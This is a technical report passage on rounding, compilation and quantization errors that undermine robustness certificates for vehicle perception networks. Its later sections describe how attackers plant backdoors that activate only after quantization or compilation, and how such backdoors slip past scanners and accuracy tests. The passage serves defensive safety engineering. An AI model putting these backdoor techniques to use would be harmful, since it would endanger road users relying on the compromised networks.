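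Murray searched over all possible 32-bit inputs, stopping after finding 30 false certificates for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, where L × ε is so small that it leaves hardly any excess to absorb rounding errors. These cases have no direct consequence for camera images, because two different images with 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Such a small radius around an image therefore contains no other image.

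At 16-bit precision, the same search found false certificates at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. The upper end corresponds to changing one pixel by more than two brightness levels. Coarse pixel values therefore no longer protect camera images in the less precise formats that vehicles are more likely to use.

Murray then looked for false certificates that would matter to a user. For each of the more than 20,000 certified images in the three test sets, Murray used an attack to search for another 8-bit image within the usual radius (0.3, 0.25 or 0.141, depending on the dataset) that the 32-bit network classified differently. The attack found none. An attack can miss counterexamples, but this is good evidence that 32-bit rounding did no practical harm to these certificates.

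The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that the networks add very large constants in one layer and cancel them in the next. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference to the output, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In floating point, adding a large constant to a value rounds off the value's last digits. Near 1,000,000, for example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds 1,000,000 to 0.30 and 0.34 and later subtracts it, both come back as 0.3125.

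| Dataset | Refuted certificates, trained weights | Refuted certificates, altered weights | Share of certified images refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the attack can miss counterexamples here too. Ordinary tests would hardly have raised suspicion, because the altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. The real-number margins were also nearly unchanged, so a developer can't rely on a wide margin without knowing how large the rounding errors are.

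### A separate bound on rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on the rounding errors. A larger constant couldn't cover these errors, because it limits only the change in scores per unit of input, and rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The argument has to cross between the two kinds of arithmetic twice. It starts from the margin that the floating-point network computes for the original image x, which can differ from the exact margin by at most E₁. The exact margin can fall by at most L × ε on the way to another image within the radius. There the floating-point network can again deviate from exact arithmetic, by at most E₂. The certificate holds if

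computed margin at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

In the example with a margin of 0.90, let E₁ be 0.02 and E₂ be 0.03. The remaining margin is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the image is still certified. If E₁ and E₂ were both 0.2 for an altered network, the remaining margin would be −0.10 and the image would not be certified. The bound E₂ has to hold for every image within the radius.

Murray computes these bounds layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding deviation after one layer, the deviation after the next is at most

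α × D + β

where α is the most that the layer can amplify an incoming deviation and β is the layer's own rounding error. With α = 2 and β = 0.001 in every layer, the bound grows from 0.001 to 0.003 and then to 0.007. The value of β rises with the size of the numbers in the layer, so large constants in the weights immediately enlarge it. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format, because the error formulas fail in that case. The bound holds for any order in which a chip adds up the products.

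The certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. The table shows how much the additional bound reduces certified accuracy on ordinary networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound tightened by measurements |
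|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

For the last column, the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. The difference between the two runs is the rounding error at the original image, apart from the very small error of the 64-bit run. The 64-bit run also shows how large the numbers in each layer are, which tightens the bound for the rest of the perturbation set.

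The loss on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the others. Murray attributes this to the size of the input compared with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is a long vector of 3,072 values, while the certified radius is only 0.141. Rounding errors grow with the length of the vector, and the certifier compares them with a small permitted change. The network's size doesn't explain the larger loss, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

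A colour camera image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at similar brightness its Euclidean norm is seven times as large. Unless the certified radius grows in proportion, the rounding bound would probably use up even more of a camera network's margin than it does on CIFAR-10.

The method certified nothing at 16 bits, partly because it assumes that the chip also keeps its running sums in 16 bits. Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests modelling this in future work.

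Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich that includes allowances for rounding. When ERAN accounts for 32-bit rounding, it keeps 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on four other image networks. Murray's certifier keeps 77% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% on the rest. The test setup favoured ERAN, since Murray let it undercount the rounding errors and gave it a smaller perturbation set. ERAN's allowances are far larger than necessary because they compound over both the width and the depth of the network.

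Murray describes ERAN's methods as sound for floating-point networks, while Szasz says that no existing verifier is. They may have different execution environments in mind. Murray assumes that every operation follows the standard rounding rules and excludes fused operations, hardware-specific kernels, and reduced-precision accelerators, all of which a vehicle's inference engine may use.

### Verifying the program code

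One way to learn the order of operations is to verify the program that carries them out. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing software verifiers, which look for errors in ordinary C programs, can do this. These tools model floating-point arithmetic, and the C code specifies the order of the additions, which the usual exchange formats for neural networks leave unspecified.

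Rounding can make even a single neuron violate a property that holds for real numbers. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger 15.0000029. A proof that assumed the function never decreases would be wrong here by a tiny amount.

Manino and colleagues collected 912 verification tasks, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers beforehand, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers returned the right answer for 11% of the tasks, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

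The verifier CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. A false alarm wastes the developer's time, but declaring a faulty program safe is worse because it would lead to a false certificate. Only one tool, PeSCo, made that mistake, on ten tasks.

| Type of task | Average share solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Single network layers | 42% |
| Activation functions | 25% |
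| Small networks built for the benchmark | 6% to 10% |
| Control networks trained by reinforcement learning | 3% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 0% |

The control networks have only two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, so a camera detector is far too large to verify this way. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, the number of wrong answers dropped from ten to zero, but the number of tasks solved also fell, from 231 to 114.

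For now, this approach suits small networks on microcontrollers, whose C code a developer can inspect. A vehicle's graphics processor runs kernels that a compiler has selected, and their code is often unavailable. Even for a microcontroller, the proof applies to the C program, which a compiler must still translate without changing the arithmetic.

Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding, by replacing each floating-point operation with an interval of real numbers wide enough to contain the rounded result and then solving the resulting problem exactly. According to Murray, the tool FMIPVerify does this, but its developers tested it only on digit and clothing images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

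### Who chose the weights and who knows the order

For a carmaker that trained its network itself, 32-bit rounding is a minor threat to a certificate, as long as the certificate includes a margin. Murray failed to refute any ordinary certificate, which is consistent with the very small differences that Yao and colleagues measured between processors. Someone who can only tamper with training images would probably struggle to produce the precise cancellations that the altered networks depend on.

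If the weights come from a supplier or a public source, the carmaker can't rely on this, so the rounding bound is worth computing. For Murray's networks, the preparation took between 5 seconds and just over 3 minutes, after which each image took a few milliseconds on a laptop. A carmaker could therefore repeat the calculation after every update. If the rounding bound suddenly eliminated nearly all of a new version's certificates, that would be a good reason to examine the weights. So far, the certifier handles only fully connected networks. Murray expects that convolutions need little new theory and that other common layers would each add a term to the bound.

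Knowing the order of operations allows tighter bounds. Yao and colleagues mention FPRev, a tool that uses measurements to work out the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds up its terms. They also mention libraries that always use the same order, which makes them slower and takes engineering effort. But an order recovered from one build may be wrong for the next if the compiler picks different kernels. A bound that holds for every order remains valid after such a change, provided that the new kernel still adds up the same products. The Winograd algorithm adds up different products because it first combines inputs and weights into other numbers, so it needs its own error analysis.

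Jia and Rinard suggest removing the errors instead of bounding them. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. Suppose that multiplying the steps gives 0.01 and the floating-point error never exceeds 0.004. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then gives the exact sum regardless of the order of addition, as integer arithmetic does.

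## Whether compilers preserve a network's decisions

A compiler can change a network's decisions through different rounding or programming errors. Statistical tests can put an upper bound on how often the compiled network and the original disagree under random noise. These tests don't cover perturbations chosen by an attacker, and nobody seems to have published one for an automotive accelerator.

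### Three levels of agreement

The strictest requirement is that the compiled engine's outputs match the original network's bit for bit. Every earlier result, including margins and box coordinates, then holds for the engine. A weaker requirement is that both versions give the same label to every possible input, which is enough to carry over a classifier's robustness certificate. In practice, developers usually check only that the labels agree on the images they tested.

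*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which a network's outputs differ between an Intel and an AMD processor for two inputs, but its decision changes for only one. The network labels the first input "shirt" on both processors, with a confidence of 0.98742348 on the Intel and 0.98742346 on the AMD. It labels the second "shirt" at 0.50000011 on the Intel processor and "coat" at 0.49999996 on the AMD.

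Bit-for-bit agreement is possible under controlled conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports running a language model in 16-bit arithmetic on seven types of graphics processor. Results were identical across ten repeats on the same processor and across different types of processor from the same generation, but they differed between generations.

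Agreement on every input is harder to establish because nobody can test them all. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) therefore distinguishes strict equivalence from "observable" equivalence, which requires only that all decisions on the tested inputs match. The open-source compiler TVM did not achieve strict equivalence even for a network with two operations.

Matching decisions on a few test inputs are weak evidence that compilation preserved a network's decisions. If the compiled engine disagrees with the original network on 1% of inputs, the chance that 100 random tests find no disagreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 tests.

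### Deviations between platforms

Schlögl and colleagues used TensorFlow to run the same trained image networks on 75 platforms. A single network and image produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. The predicted labels rarely changed on natural images, so accuracy figures did not reveal these differences.

On CPUs, the differences came from how many numbers a processor handles at once and how many cores share the work, since both affect the order in which numbers are added. On GPUs, they came from the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow timed the algorithms and picked the fastest, as TensorRT does, but repeated the timing every time it started. In 33 runs on one GPU, it used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

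These measurements used a version of TensorFlow that is now old. With TensorRT, such variation arises only when the developer builds a new engine.

Outputs also differ between newer accelerators. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the outputs of 87,840 models across AI accelerators from several manufacturers. When its list of positions contained duplicates, an operation that enlarges a grid of activations always gave the same result on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different results over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

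### A test with three verdicts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, describe a statistical test for compiled networks. The developer chooses a distribution of inputs, such as random noise around one image, and a threshold θ for the share p of inputs on which the two versions may disagree. The program draws random inputs, runs both versions on each and records whether the labels differ. From these results it computes a lower and an upper confidence limit for p:

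accept if the upper limit is at most θ

reject if the lower limit is above θ + η

leave the case open if neither happens before a fixed maximum number of draws

With θ = 1% and η = 0.5%, accepting means that p is at most 1%, and rejecting means that it is above 1.5%. If p is 1.2%, either verdict would be wrong, so the program should give neither. The chances of a wrong acceptance and of a wrong rejection are each at most δ, usually 1%.

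The program can check the limits after every draw and stop early. Each check adds another chance of a misleading streak, so the limits have to be wider than in a test of fixed length. For a threshold of 0.1%, a developer who fixed the number of draws in advance would need 4,603 without a disagreement. ProCerDCL needed about 12,400 draws in the easiest cases, but it rejected one faulty engine after a median of about 1,000.

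An older method, PROVERO, used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws in a related task, and it gives a weaker guarantee because it must always accept or reject. Li and colleagues also ran ProCerDCL 12,000 times on simulated data with a known p. It gave one wrong verdict, when p was exactly θ + η.

### Assumptions and batch size

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution and the developer can run both versions on each input. It also assumes that an input's result never depends on earlier runs or on the other images in its batch, the group the chip processes together.

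Li and colleagues checked the last assumption on about 100,000 noisy images. Repeating a batch, reordering it or replacing half its images never changed a decision. Processing images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions for one TensorRT engine and 1 of 25,600 for another, because TensorRT picks different kernels for different batch sizes.

A rate of 4 in 25,088 is well below a threshold of 1 in 1,000 but above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. A vehicle often processes only one image or a few at a time, so the developer should run the test at the batch size the vehicle uses on the road.

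### Results for two compilers

The experiments cover 24 image classification tasks and two compilers, TensorRT and PyTorch's TorchInductor. The networks have between 60,000 and 80 million weights. For each image, Li and colleagues searched for the largest noise radius at which at least 99% of noisy copies kept the original label. They then used noise of this size to compare the compiled network with the original.

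At a threshold of one disagreement in 1,000, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. The cases cover 20 images from each of 21 tasks, tested with both compilers. They exclude the three tasks that use ImageNet photographs, which are probably the closest to a vehicle's camera images.

The disagreement rate depended more on the compiler than on the type of network. The median rate was about 4 in 10,000 for TorchInductor and 0.7 in 10,000 for TensorRT, whose engines used 32-bit numbers in this test. Differences between the networks were clearer at a stricter threshold. The table shows how many images ProCerDCL accepted.

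| Network and images | Compiler | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | TensorRT | 49 of 49 | 34 of 49 | 49 of 49 |
| ResNet-34, house numbers | TensorRT | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| VGG-16, house numbers | TorchInductor | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TorchInductor | 48 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

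At 30 images a second, one disagreement in 1,000 would mean one about every 33 seconds, which may be too often for a vehicle. But the test's noise doesn't represent ordinary driving, so the actual rate could be much lower or higher.

ProCerDCL needs only a yes-or-no answer for each input, so a developer could adapt it to detectors by counting a disagreement whenever a box disappears or moves by more than 3 pixels, though Li and colleagues tested only classifiers.

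### The network's own sensitivity

Noise that changes an engine's label may also change the original network's label, so the compiler isn't necessarily responsible. Li and colleagues repeated their radius search on the uncompiled networks and got almost exactly the same radii. In four detailed comparisons, 95.1% to 99.8% of the noisy images that changed the engine's label also changed the original's.

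The compiler therefore accounted for at most 4.9% of the changes. If 1% of noisy images get a new label, the compiler is responsible for at most about 5 images in 10,000. A robustness test of the engine alone mainly measures the network and can easily miss a compiler error.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss or find

Li and colleagues altered the weights of one layer in a compiled ResNet-18 to imitate a compiler that computes a constant incorrectly. They compared the altered network with the original on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and on noisy copies of 30 images. The table includes disagreements under noise only where the noise did not change the original network's label.

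| Change to the weights | Changed labels on clean images | Disagreements under noise | Verdicts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.025% | 30 accepted |
| 2% | 0 | 0.038% | 26 accepted, 4 open |
| 20% | 1 | 0.21% | 9 accepted, 5 open, 16 rejected |
| 120% | 18 | 3.8% | 7 accepted, 23 rejected |

Testing on clean images did not reveal the 2% fault at all. Adding noise produced about 50% more disagreements than usual, but ProCerDCL would have needed a threshold of about 3 in 10,000 to detect the fault. A developer has to know the normal disagreement rate to choose a useful threshold.

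Li and colleagues also reproduced two real faults in Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to TensorRT. One affected an operation that reads brightness values between pixels. Halfway between pixels with values of 100 and 200, it should return 150, but the faulty engine returned the nearest pixel's value, 100 or 200. This changed 52 of 10,000 predictions (0.52%) on clean digit images and 6.5% of predictions on noisy ones. ProCerDCL rejected the engine on all 30 images tested.

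The other fault changed 1,942 of 10,000 clean predictions by a transformer network running in 16-bit arithmetic. Depending on the image, it affected between 0% and 99% of the noisy copies. ProCerDCL rejected 21 images, left 6 undecided and accepted 3, so a developer who checked only a few images could have missed the fault.

Ordinary testing would have found both faults, given enough images. For the smaller fault, testing 1,000 random clean images would have about a 99% chance of revealing at least one changed prediction, but testing 100 would miss the fault 59% of the time.

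Some faults appear only if a test uses the affected operation. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) reports that the compiler ONNX-MLIR put channels in the wrong order when it rearranged blocks of pixels. An AI agent given rules about what each operation should do found the error, while an agent without these rules never tested the operation. In tests of TVM, 11 faults left the numerical outputs of the default compilation unchanged, so comparing those outputs could not have revealed them.

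### Random and chosen perturbations

Random changes to an image's pixels mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all move a network's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is the sum of n pixel values, each weighted by 1 or −1. Random changes of size r typically move the score by r√n, while chosen ones move it by rn. The chosen changes therefore have √n times the effect, which is 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

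If two versions of a network disagree on only one in a million noisy images, 13,000 random draws would almost certainly miss the disagreement, but an attacker may find such an image by following the gradient. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes specially made images that an unchanged network classifies differently depending on which mathematical library it uses.

Li and colleagues attacked real 8-bit TensorRT engines for two networks and succeeded on 55.3% and 65.3% of the inputs. For 199 of 200 images, ProCerDCL found a radius within which at most 1% of random perturbations changed the label. These results are compatible because the attacks searched for the worst perturbation, while ProCerDCL limited the share of random perturbations that change the label.

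The attack succeeded when the engine's label differed from the one the original network gave the clean image, so its success rates don't separate the effects of compilation and quantization from the network's own weaknesses. But the compiler clearly affects those rates. With TorchInductor, the attack succeeded on 71% and 84% of inputs in two tests using the default kernels, but on only 31% and 21% using automatically tuned ones. An attacker who can also alter the network's weights could exploit such differences.

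### Evidence from vehicle hardware

Shafi, Rai and colleagues (2021) provide the closest controlled evidence in *Demystifying TensorRT*. They built several engines from each network on two Jetson Xavier boards, which are related to NVIDIA's vehicle computers, and ran them on 60,000 degraded photographs. Some pairs of engines built on the same board agreed on every image, while others disagreed on up to 497, or 0.8%. Pairs of engines from different boards disagreed on 288 to 485 images.

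These rates are up to eight times ProCerDCL's threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the images were difficult. Half had the strongest noise level, at which three of the networks got 86% to 90% of the labels wrong, so many disagreements were probably between two wrong labels.

Shafi and colleagues also report that TensorRT reduced ResNet-18's error on clean images from 55% to 36%, which they attribute to less overfitting. A difference in how they prepared the images for the two versions seems a more likely cause, so this comparison provides little evidence about compilation.

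They tested only the boards' graphics processors. In its release notes for vehicle software, NVIDIA (2023) warns that large batches may produce incorrect outputs on the separate deep learning accelerator and recommends at most 64 images per batch. NVIDIA also reports that an 8-bit YOLOv5 detector on this accelerator in a Jetson Orin board had an average precision of 37.3, compared with 37.4 for the 32-bit version, but it doesn't compare the two image by image.

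Individual users have also reported mismatches. In the forum thread *TensorRT gives different results on Jetson Orin*, NVIDIA staff reproduced a deviation that the user had not seen on other processors. In *Inference Discrepancy Between TensorRT 10.13.2 (Thor) and 8.6.2 (Orin)*, a user reports different results from the same network and input on two hardware generations, which also ran different TensorRT versions. Such reports can't show how common the problem is.

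### Tool qualification under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers software tools in Part 8, clause 11. According to Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, a developer classifies a tool by whether an error in it could affect the safety of the product and how likely the development process is to prevent or detect that error. The resulting tool confidence level ranges from TCL1, which requires no qualification, to TCL3, which applies to tools whose errors could affect safety and would probably go unnoticed.

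These rules apply to deep-learning compilers. Guo writes that they cover all tools used to develop a safety-related system and lists TVM among the tools for AI development. According to Arm, a compiler toolchain is generally TCL3. Model Engineering Solutions, a software quality consultancy, writes that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires confidence in AI development tools and that clause 11 offers a suitable method.

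A developer can qualify a tool by citing experience from earlier use, assessing how its maker developed it, validating it, or showing that its development followed a safety standard. For TCL3 tools and the strictest safety level, ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends the last two. Qualifying open-source compilers is difficult because they often lack the necessary quality records, although anyone can inspect and validate their code.

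Siemens points out that the level also depends on how the developer uses the tool. In Guo's example, a training tool is TCL3 if the developer tests the resulting network on 500 images, but may become TCL1 if they test it on many more. If the same reasoning applied to compilers, finding no disagreement on 500 random images would be fairly weak evidence, because it shows with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below 0.6%.

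NVIDIA provides a separate safety runtime to load and run engines in the vehicle. The 2023 release notes distinguish it from a "proxy" runtime, which runs on development computers and is not safety-certified. Because the two have different implementations, matching decisions on the proxy don't replace a test on the vehicle's computer. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0* also documents a consistency checker that validates the finished engine file.

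In TensorRT 11, NVIDIA removed a check that rejected unsuitable networks before compilation. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, the compiler alone now enforces the limits on what a safety engine may contain. Those limits concern which operations are permitted, so a network can satisfy them and still make some different decisions after compilation.

Compiler qualification is meant to catch malfunctions, and a compiler that chooses a faster kernel with different rounding isn't malfunctioning. A fully qualified compiler can therefore build two engines from the same network whose decisions differ on some images, so the developer still has to compare each new build with the original.

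## Whether an attacker can prepare a network that changes when deployed

An attacker who chooses a network's weights can make it pass its tests at full precision and misbehave after quantization or compilation. Rounding errors mostly cancel out in an ordinary network, but the attacker can choose weights that make them add up. Researchers have shown this repeatedly with image classifiers, often at 8 bits. Most of these attacks plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image.

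### Many networks behind the same integers

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) points out that quantization rounds different weights to the same value, as when 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11. A vast number of full-precision networks therefore turn into the same quantized one. If that quantized network contains a backdoor, a malicious supplier can look for a full-precision version that behaves well and deliver that one for inspection.

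Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of 1, each multiplied by a weight, and the rounding step is 0.02. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.01. If the errors are random, the sum typically shifts by about 0.18, but an attacker who chooses weights that all round in the same direction can shift it by as much as 10.

The margin argument holds against this attack only if the bound on the deviation is proven, because an attacker can keep the deviation small on ordinary test images and make it large on images with the trigger. Even a proven bound covers only the perturbation set, and a trigger such as a white square usually lies outside that set, so a network with a valid certificate can still contain a backdoor.

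### Backdoors activated by quantization

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who supplies a pretrained network, controls its training, and knows the data and architecture. They tested three aims, the crudest of which was to destroy the network's accuracy once it was quantized. A ResNet-18 with 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. Any accuracy test of the quantized network would reveal this attack.

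Another aim was to make quantization change the label of one chosen image. In ten attempts on the classifier VGG16, the full-precision network always labelled the chosen image correctly, and the 8-bit version always gave it the attacker's label. Accuracy was 85.6% in both formats, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. A robustness certificate for that image could be correct for the full-precision network even though the quantized network mislabelled the unmodified image. The same attack succeeded in only one of ten attempts on an 8-bit MobileNetV2.

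The third aim was a backdoor, which makes the network assign images containing a trigger to the attacker's class. Hong and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the network assigned 9% to 29% of these images to that class at full precision and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. About 10% is normal without a backdoor.

Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated the experiment in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. The table compares the backdoor's success rates in the two studies. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

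| Network and images | 2021: 32 bits | 2021: 8 bits | 2021: 4 bits | 2026: 32 bits | 2026: 8 bits | 2026: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 31% | 96% | 13% | 13% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 99% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 9% | 97% | 100% | 11% | 86% | 89% |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 73% | 99% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 22% | 94% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
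| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 97% | 97% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

Evans and Tanner also tested an older network, AlexNet, where the attack succeeded 92% and 97% of the time at 8 bits. The 8-bit backdoor exceeded 90% success in five of their eight combinations of network and dataset. Both studies failed to activate it in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits. The 73% for VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet averages runs with very different results, so the attack probably failed completely in some of them. The finer steps of 8-bit numbers make the attack less reliable but don't prevent it.

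Ma and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that an attacker doesn't need a special conversion tool. They used TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for running networks on phones and small devices, and a test version of PyTorch Mobile to convert networks, including classifiers for German traffic signs, to 8 bits. After this standard conversion, the backdoors worked close to 100% of the time. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the tool would not solve the problem, because post-training quantization itself causes it.

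The attacker may not have to supply the network. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which many participants train a shared network and send in weight changes. When the attacker controlled 5 of 100 participants, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20% to 81% after quantization.

### Transfer between quantization methods

An attacker may not know how the carmaker will quantize the network. Hong and colleagues found that backdoors prepared for a separate scale per filter also worked with one scale per layer, but backdoors prepared for one scale per layer did not work with a separate scale per filter. The 8-bit backdoor in ResNet-18 still succeeded about 99% of the time under two quantization methods that treat outliers specially. A third method, which minimizes the squared rounding error, reduced the success rate to about 25%. The rate rose to 88% when the researchers stopped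 clamping the activations, so most of the protection came from the clamping.

*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer more systematically. In this attack, quantization triggers the backdoor, and the quantized network assigns nearly every image to the class the attacker chose. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10 when the carmaker's quantization method matches the attacker's and when it doesn't.

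| Attacker prepared for | Carmaker uses method 1 | Carmaker uses method 2 | Carmaker uses method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 85.2% | 51.3% | 83.6% |
| Method 2 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 45.3% |
| Method 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 86.1% |

Changing the method stopped the attack almost completely in three of the six mismatched cases and hardly weakened it in one. A carmaker can't tell in advance which case applies, because it doesn't know which method the attacker prepared for.

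### Backdoors activated by compilation

Compilation without quantization changes a network much less. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues ran ordinary networks on 100 test images before and after compilation, and the deviation was always below one millionth. They then prepared networks that amplify such deviations when a trigger is present. The networks planted to test verifiers exploit the same weakness in floating-point arithmetic.

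Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a network for others to download and has access to the compiler they will use, but doesn't modify it. They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger had no effect beyond chance, and four programs that scan networks for backdoors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of images. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled networks agreed at least 99.9% of the time. In a further test with TensorRT, the trigger worked on 100% of images.

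Some of these backdoors also worked with compilers they weren't prepared for, but an attacker can restrict a backdoor to one combination of compiler and hardware. Chen and colleagues prepared a network whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics processor, and only at the chance rate of about 11% in the five other combinations. A carmaker that tested such a network on a workstation could miss a backdoor that works only on the vehicle's chip.

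These experiments used floating-point networks. In an 8-bit engine, rounding the activations would probably erase most deviations of a millionth, except where a value lies almost exactly halfway between two quantization steps. In such engines, quantization gives an attacker much larger deviations to exploit than compilation does.

### Natural triggers in popular networks

Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, which they had no reason to suspect of tampering. They altered ordinary photographs until a model's two highest scores were nearly equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of trials. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found one in 31 of the models.

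This shows that compilation can change the decisions of widely used, unaltered networks. The search may have missed triggers in the other models, so the figure of 31 could be too low. But it doesn't mean that 31% of models contain a backdoor, or that compilation often changes their labels on ordinary images. The search deliberately produced inputs for which the original network had hardly any preference between two labels. Requiring even a small margin between the labels would have ruled out these inputs, as it would the images that Jia and Rinard darkened.

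Natural triggers are also much harder to use on a road than a small sticker. In one example, the search replaced 25,373 pixels, about half the image if it measured 224 by 224 pixels. Surprisingly, the label kept changing even with so many random pixels, which would normally move the scores by far more than a millionth. The deviations in these large models may have been greater than in the small networks.

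Retraining doesn't remove natural triggers. After fine-tuning three smaller networks, Chen and colleagues still found between 88 and 126 triggers in searches that started from 1,000 inputs. This is expected because every classifier has inputs where two scores tie, and retraining only changes which inputs those are.

### Images that fool only the deployed version

An attacker can also exploit the difference between two versions of a network without influencing its training. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) searched for small changes to an image that make the 8-bit network wrong while the full-precision one stays right. With access to both versions of three ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images. With access only to the 8-bit network, which an attacker might extract from a device, it succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2%. Without either network's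 weights, it succeeded on 30.3% to 77.2%.

The original and quantized versions of these networks already disagreed on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images, although quantization lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The 8-bit ResNet-50 got 1,510 images wrong that the original got right, and 925 right that the original got wrong.

Such attacks are hard to investigate if engineers debug only the full-precision network. Suppose a vehicle sends back an image in which it missed a stop sign. An engineer who runs the image through the full-precision network sees the correct label and may blame the camera or dismiss the report. Running the image through the deployed network too would show that the two disagree.

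The experiments changed digital images, so they don't show how well the attack would work after printing, at different distances or in changing light. But they give developers a practical way to search for the large deviations that would invalidate the margin argument.

### Tests on object detectors

There is little published evidence on detectors. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, using everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. Their main paper gives success rates only for classifiers, and the detector results are in a supplement. Their attack needs no trigger in the image, so their results don't show whether a small sticker could make a quantized detector miss a pedestrian.

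Ma and colleagues' test on a traffic-sign classifier seems to be the closest to road perception. Quantization doesn't limit these attacks to classifiers, since a detector's weights are rounded in the same way. But a detector has to respond to a trigger at many distances and positions, and it also outputs box coordinates, so the success rates for classifiers may not apply to detectors.

### Inspecting the deployed network

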